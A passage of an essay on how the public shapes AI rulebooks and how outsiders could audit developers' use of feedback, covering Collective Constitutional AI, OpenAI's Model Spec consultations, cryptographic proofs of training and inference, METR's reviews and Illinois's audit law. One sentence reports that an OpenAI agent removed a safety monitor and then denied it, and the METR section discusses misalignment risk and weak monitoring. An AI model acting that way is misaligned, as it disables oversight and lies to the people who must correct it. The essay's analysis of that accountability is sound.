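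Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 separate ideas in it and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas, partly because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a constitution of similar length. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements were accepted. When they describe what they told participants, Huang and colleagues mention neither the formula nor the cut-off.

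A participant who had known both could sometimes have gained by voting dishonestly. Suppose there is room for one more idea and each group has ten members. Nine people in group A and eight in group B agree with statement X, which scores 0.72. All ten in A and seven in B agree with statement Y, which scores 0.70, so X gets the place. A member of group B who likes both but prefers Y can vote against X. X's score then falls to 0.63, and Y gets the place.

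The real vote was larger, but each person voted on only some of the statements. If votes were spread evenly, each statement received about 139 votes, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group. One person in that group could then change a statement's score by nearly 0.02. Participants who don't know the rule can't easily manipulate it, but they also can't check whether the researchers followed it.

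Three researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities, and its principles more often encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour.

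### What the votes changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the training data and the number of training steps. Differences in the models' behaviour should therefore come from the text of the constitutions.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
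| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from people's choices between models (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Similarity to the opinions of American political groups | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

Bias fell by a comparatively large amount for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. In another test, raters' choices put the two models 22 Elo points apart, which means one would win about 53 percent of direct comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this score harmlessness in their text and harmfulness in their table, so it is unclear which model did better.

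A representative sample of Americans chose the principles, yet the resulting model's answers on political questions were less like Americans' own. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model had learned to be impartial and so declined more often to give an opinion. The difference doesn't mean that the model failed to follow the public's principles, since someone can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep quiet about politics.

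None of these tests measures whether the model follows the principles people voted for, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025) also noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The closest evidence comes from prompts that two of the researchers wrote after reading both constitutions. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. They designed the prompts to bring out differences, so the answers show what kind of difference exists but not how common it is.

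The comparison also can't separate the effect of the voting from that of the constitution's content. If Anthropic's staff had written a constitution that stressed objectivity and accessibility, they might have produced much the same model. Training a third model on statements drawn at random from the 275 would have shown what the voting added.

Huang and colleagues' results concern a research model. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2, which was publicly available at the time, but only for reference, because it had product features that the other two models lacked. At least one idea did reach a commercial product. Anthropic wrote in the March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had taken a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to Claude's constitution.

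### Grants for democratic experiments

OpenAI began by offering ten grants of $100,000 to outside teams that would test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the ten winners learned.

The Collective Dialogues team asked Americans to develop policy guidelines for AI assistants, including on vaccine information. Every resulting guideline had more than 72 percent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike.

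Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. This makes a consultation harder to trust even if nobody falsifies a result, because a developer that is free to repeat a survey can do so until it gets an answer it prefers, then truthfully report that the public gave it.

In two of the projects, taking part made people more likely to think that the public could help guide AI. People can believe this and still doubt that OpenAI will act on what they say. Participants in other discussions were cautious about how much influence democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers, and some wanted to know when organisers had used AI to draft policy.

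The grants produced prototypes and code. OpenAI planned to test some of them on its own models and announced a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its systems.

### Rankings and OpenAI's rulebook

OpenAI's later consultations concerned the Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI announced a new version and reported that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which had directly informed some of the changes.

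OpenAI's *Collective alignment* gave a fuller account in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI selected the prompts in advance and did not ask participants to read the Spec.

To find out where people disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material and criticism of conspiracy theories.

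The 80 percent figure compares people with one AI model's reading of the Spec, not with how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI points out that this ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which may have affected how it interpreted the rules. It may therefore have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec.

High agreement is also weak evidence of influence. If participants already agree with the document, OpenAI can leave it unchanged whether or not it is listening to them. The informative cases are those where participants disagree with the document.

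OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that improved agreement with the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

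OpenAI's internal reviewers used no formula to assess the proposals, but weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants had not considered. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) lists tailored political content and erotica as the two areas where OpenAI did not adopt what participants wanted.

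OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants judged one conversation at a time and didn't have to consider mass political persuasion or children using the same product. But these were also subjects on which the public and the company disagreed, and the company made the final decision. OpenAI at least disclosed the refusals, although disclosure risks the frustration effect that Folger described.

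OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The highest rules bind everyone, while users and developers can override many of the lower ones. Public input is therefore most likely to change defaults that individual users could often have changed themselves.

OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It published the survey data, so other researchers can derive their own proposals and compare them with the ones OpenAI adopted, but they can't reconstruct the internal review.

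### From the rulebook to the chatbot

Changing the Model Spec does not by itself change a model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document usually describes behaviour that the company expects its models to reach within three months. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation.

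With that post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI believes the results show broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and that a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. The scores, which OpenAI charts by section of the Spec, can show whether models follow the rules on political content, but not whether they would have behaved differently if OpenAI had not sought public input.

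*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) instead tested existing models against what people had said they wanted. In the survey of about 1,000 people, participants had also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and they could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. For each prompt, the researchers condensed the criteria into at most four that were popular and compatible. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models they tested generally met two of the four.

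As a check on the method, 982 people, including 685 from the original survey, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. In individual comparisons, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The scores therefore reflect something people care about, but they often fail to predict a particular person's choice.

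A longer version of the scoring keeps all the criteria and weights each one by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If one person writes a criterion that no other participant sees and rates it 10, its weight is also 10. Someone who knew this formula and expected OpenAI to train its models on the scores would have good reason to write several criteria and give them all the highest rating. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to diagnose differences between models, not as a training target, and emphasise that the criteria reflect participants' views, not OpenAI's.

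| Case | How the developer combined the answers | Resulting text | Link to a model | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Group-aware consensus, with a cut-off at 95 ideas | A new constitution | A research model, and one principle in Claude 3's constitution | Lower social bias in the research model |
| OpenAI's grants | Each team chose its own method | Guidelines and prototypes | Planned tests | None given in OpenAI's summary |
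| OpenAI's collective alignment | Drafts by AI and researchers, then internal review | Some changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec as a whole | Compliance by section, not by where a rule came from |
| *CoVal* | Average ratings, condensed into a few criteria | Criteria for each prompt | Tests of existing models | Models met about two of four criteria |

### Everyday feedback and the current Model Spec

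Far more people can send a developer feedback while using a chatbot than will join a survey of 1,000. In the March 2026 post, OpenAI writes that it has made many changes to the Model Spec because of public feedback, which it gathers from feedback forms, published criticism and its democratic-input projects. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI does not say in the post how much weight it gives each kind of feedback or how many changes each led to.

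Even with a thumbs-up button, users may not know what effect an honest rating will have. If a developer kept a style of answer whenever most ratings were positive, people who liked the style would do best to press thumbs up, and they could not exaggerate how much they liked it with a single press. But a developer might instead train a model to imitate highly rated answers as a whole. Then a user who presses thumbs down because a correct answer was rude may also discourage the correct content. A user who fears this may press thumbs up and not report the rudeness.

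People may also misread the response to their feedback. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a subsection on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user who complains about long answers and starts getting shorter ones may conclude that the company listened, when the chatbot has adapted only to them. Another user's rating may help shape the next model for everyone, but that user will see no sign of it.

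*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The change makes it harder to trace the effect of public input on behaviour, because it is easier to test whether a model obeys a specific rule than whether it shows care. *C3AI* describes research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles made models relatively harmless, but specific ones were better for steering finer details of behaviour.

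*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that written principles are still much easier for the public to understand and debate than the private choices of paid raters. This is a fair point in favour of both constitutions and the Model Spec, but it does not show how much the public decides. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has asked people where they disagree with the new version's balance and admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. A week before the update, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

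OpenAI promises to keep improving the Spec and its models as it learns from research, use and feedback. This promise is almost impossible to break, because OpenAI does not specify what any particular set of answers should lead to. A user whose suggestion goes nowhere can suppose that most people disagreed, that a reviewer saw a risk or that training has not caught up yet. These explanations are all innocent, and some may be true. The promise gives users who care enough to respond little reason not to exaggerate a mild preference.

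## How a stated rule for AI feedback could be checked

OpenAI's promise to learn from feedback is so open-ended that outsiders have nothing definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly complains that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and so thinks much of the talk about "auditing" them is premature.

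Suppose a developer promised to set a chatbot's strictness at the median of its users' reports. Users would still have to believe that the developer counted every report and took the median, and that the chatbot they use reflects the result.

### Catching a false median

Suppose the same five users report 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, but the developer wants a stricter chatbot and announces a median of 8. No user can disprove this alone, because the other four could all have reported 8. As before, the users who reported 2, 3 and 5 must combine their reports to prove that the true median is no higher than 5.

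The proof depends on knowing that there were only five reports. If the developer never published the number, it could claim there were seven (2, 3, 5, 8, 8, 8 and 9), which have a median of 8. The three users also have to find one another and reveal what they reported. Grigoryan and Möller point out that their auditability index therefore also measures how much privacy people must give up to expose a breach.

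The developer could let users check the rule by publishing all the reports without names. Each user's device would pick a long random code and send it with the report. The developer would return a digitally signed receipt and later publish a list of codes and reports. Users could then find their own report by its code, and anyone could recompute the median. A user whose report was missing or altered could show the receipt as evidence.

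The code has to come from the user's device. If the developer issued the codes, it could give the same one to two users who both reported 3. Both would take the same line for their own, and the developer could fill the spare line with an 8.

Receipts work only if some people check them. If each user has a 5 percent chance of checking, a developer that alters 10 reports has a 60 percent chance of escaping detection, but one that alters 50 has only an 8 percent chance. Receipts also let people prove to someone else how they reported, which makes it easier to buy or coerce reports, as it does with votes in elections.

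### Invented reports

Once the list is public, the developer can't simply announce 8, but it can add two reports of 8 that it wrote itself. The list then reads 2, 3, 5, 8, 8, 8 and 9, and its median is 8. All five real users find their own reports on the list, and anyone who recomputes the median also gets 8.

If n people report and more than half of them, L, are below the developer's target, the number of invented reports it needs at the target is

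2L + 1 − n.

In the example, this is 6 + 1 − 5 = 2. If 600 of 1,001 users reported less than 8, the developer would need to invent 200 reports, about one in six of those on the final list.

Proof of personhood could stop a developer from inventing participants. An issuer checks that each applicant is a different living person, for example by scanning their irises, and gives them a digital credential that works once per consultation without revealing who they are. The developer could still pay 200 real people to report 8. People might also sell their credentials, and anyone who refused the scan would be unable to take part.

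Another option is for an independent body, such as a polling company, to register the participants and publish how many there are. If it registered five people, a list of seven reports must be wrong. A published count would have been useful in Anthropic's 2023 consultation, where the sizes of the two opinion groups don't add up to the stated number of participants. But if 1,000 people register and only 700 report, a developer that colluded with the polling company could make up the other 300 reports.

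An auditor could catch both kinds of fraud by telephoning a random sample of the supposed participants. If 200 of 1,201 reports are invented, a sample of 20 has about a 97 percent chance of including at least one invented report. Some real participants won't answer, so the auditor would need another way to confirm that they exist. The polling company could keep the contact details so that the developer never learns who said what.

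Ratings from everyday use are harder to check. One person can open several accounts, and a thumbs-down means little without the conversation it refers to, which may be private. The developer could publish sealed commitments to the ratings, like those in sealed-bid auctions, and let an auditor open a random sample.

### Proving how a model was trained

Even an honestly calculated median of 5 has no effect until the developer trains a model on it. Ideally, the developer would prove that it had run a stated training procedure on stated data, and that this produced a particular model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practical proofs of this kind worked mostly for models as simple as logistic regression, a basic statistical method. A later system needed about 15 minutes of computing to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate,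 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, and chatbots are much larger and take many more steps to train.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are optimistic about verifying training. But they write that no technical method for doing so exists yet, so regulators who base rules on how much computing power a model used have to rely on what developers tell them.

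Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a fact about the finished model instead of its training:

1. An auditor chooses a way of scoring the model, such as how much probability it gives to a set of good answers.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
3. The auditor reveals the test questions and answers.
4. The developer proves what the committed model scored on them, without revealing the weights.

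The developer has to finalize the model before seeing the test, so it can't train the model to pass. The main operations in the proof took between 41 and 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The time required doesn't depend on how long the training lasted.

The method can also show that a model scores better than an earlier one. A developer could therefore commit to one model before consulting users and another afterward, then prove that the second gives more probability to answers with the strictness users asked for. This would not prove that the users' reports caused the change.

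To show that, the developer would have to prove something about its training data, and there is no practical way to do so for a large chatbot. Proving that the data included the users' reports would not be enough, since later training on other data could cancel their effect. An auditor might look for indirect signs, such as whether the model gives unusually high probability to participants' comments. Models often do this with text they have memorised, so it would suggest that the developer had trained on the comments. But the same test could let a stranger discover whose private comments were in the data, and a model can memorise a comment without following it.

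### Proving which model answered

A model's test results matter to users only if that model is the one answering them. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how a provider could silently switch to a cheaper model or return stored answers, and says that only contracts deter this today. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an informal survey, adds that these contracts typically don't tie the model a customer pays for to the weights that run.

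Cryptographic proofs could show whether an operator followed its stated rule, but until recently they took far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, from a model with 7 billion weights. Another system would have needed about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights.

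In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. One graphics chip (GPU) can prove about 110 tokens a second, and an ordinary processor can check a request of 1,024 tokens in about 17 seconds (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, 2026).

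| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through the model | 13 billion | 803 seconds, after 986 seconds of preparation |
| Compiler cited in *DiFR* (2025) | One token | 7 billion | About 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A score on an auditor's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| FlashProve (2026) | A request of 1,024 tokens | 400 billion | About 9 seconds, after 39 minutes of preparation for each model |

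FlashProve still uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. A provider could reduce this computing by proving only some replies, as long as someone else picked them at random after the provider had sent them. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7 percent to the provider's computing. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 10,000 of a million replies, its chance of escaping every check would be less than 1 in 10,000. But if a single user received 20 replies from the wrong model, the chance that any of them was checked would be only 2 percent.

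*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes sampling further by having the provider seal a record of the whole calculation and open only a few parts of it. For a model with 7 billion weights, this took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof using zkLLM. A single check is more likely than a full proof to miss a false calculation, and each check reveals a few of the model's weights to the customer.

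FlashProve is not ready for users to rely on. Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress", and Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the working code all describe the same system.

Special hardware is an alternative that requires less computing. Some chips have a sealed area that can sign a statement of which software and weights it loaded, and checking the signature takes little computation. The same chips could in principle keep a record of a training run. But users have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's protection against tampering.

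A developer could also make a chatbot stricter without changing its weights, by adding hidden instructions to every conversation. Evaluators would have to test the model with those instructions in place, and users would need proof that the developer hadn't changed them since the test.

### Comparing behaviour before and after

Users can run some tests without the developer's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security checks on hosted models, describes a test that compares a provider's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. With about ten answers per question, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, so it caught a typical kind of tampering about three times in four. If the model is closed, outsiders have no trusted copy and can only compare its answers with its earlier ones, which shows whether the model has changed.

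After a consultation, users expect the model to change, so they also need to know in which direction. Suppose users asked for a less strict chatbot. An auditor could put similar questions to the old and new models and have people count the refusals without knowing which model gave them. If refusals fell from 30 to 24 percent, 500 questions for each model would be just enough to distinguish the fall from chance, while 100 would be far too few. The auditor should keep the questions secret until the developer has committed to the new model. Otherwise a good score might show only that the developer had trained for the test, a problem that Cotra sees in companies' measures of alignment.

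The new model may also refuse less for reasons unrelated to the consultation, such as better training data or a change of product strategy. To isolate the effect of users' reports, the developer would have to train two otherwise identical versions, one with the reports and one without, much as Anthropic trained one research model on its own constitution and another on the public's. Only the developer can do this, so an outside auditor would have to observe the training or trust the developer's account of it.

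### What an auditor on the inside can see

Until proofs of training become practical, the main alternative is to let a third party inspect the developer's records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company doesn't simply publish the evidence for its safety claims. Some of it could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive. The company has instead begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's.

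A review from the same month shows what such access can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only the public version would have been too reassured.

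The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access the company later announced. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

METR got much more access for its next assessment but could publish less of what it learned. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also wrote a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

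Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant. METR's public criticisms show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but it has no power to demand a document that Anthropic withholds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

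### Audits required by law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires audits of developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that, from 2028, these developers must hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with the Act's requirements for a safety framework. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Cooley (2026), a law firm, sees this as part of a wider move from asking companies to document their procedures to making them show that the procedures work, and compares it with audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

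METR examined the risk of catastrophe in its reviews, and the Illinois framework deals with similar dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. Neither METR's reviews nor the Illinois audits cover how a developer combines feedback, so a developer could pass both and still have invented half the reports in a public consultation.

A feedback audit would be simpler in some ways, because the auditor would have a definite rule to check. The auditor could compare the published list with the developer's records, phone a sample of participants, recompute the median and watch the developer train the two versions of the model. It could choose which consultation to examine after the results were out, so the developer would have to keep every one ready for audit. Because the auditor would see personal data, it would need rules on what it could copy or keep.

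The penalty for cheating also has to be large enough to deter it. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, reports that the Illinois Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies that the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A developer that saved $5 million by breaking the rules would still profit even if it were sure to be caught, unless the publicity cost it more than the remaining gain. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the Act, so users cannot sue under it. A feedback scheme could instead require a deposit that goes to the participants if an auditor proves a breach.

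### Leaving room to correct the rule

Developers have reasons to avoid binding promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The same argument applies to feedback, because users might vote for a lenient chatbot shortly before the developer discovers that it will help people make a dangerous virus.

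A developer can keep some control without encouraging people to exaggerate if it announces the limits before it collects any reports. Suppose it promises to use the median but never to set strictness below 6. The five users' median is 5, so the developer sets strictness to 6. The user who reported 5 would prefer a lower setting but can't get one by reporting 2, because the minimum applies either way. Every user still does best by reporting honestly.

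If the developer instead waits for the result and then compromises between the median and its own preference, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose it wants 8 and settles halfway. Honest reports give a median of 5 and a setting of 6.5. If the user at 5 reports 2, the median falls to 3 and the setting to 5.5, closer to what that user wants. Users who expect such a compromise have the same reason to exaggerate, even if the developer intends to keep its promise.

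No developer can foresee every danger, so it may sometimes have to override a result. The Illinois Act offers a model for doing this openly. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A feedback rule could require the same for every override, along with the original median. Users could then count the overrides and see whether they always moved the result in the direction the developer preferred.
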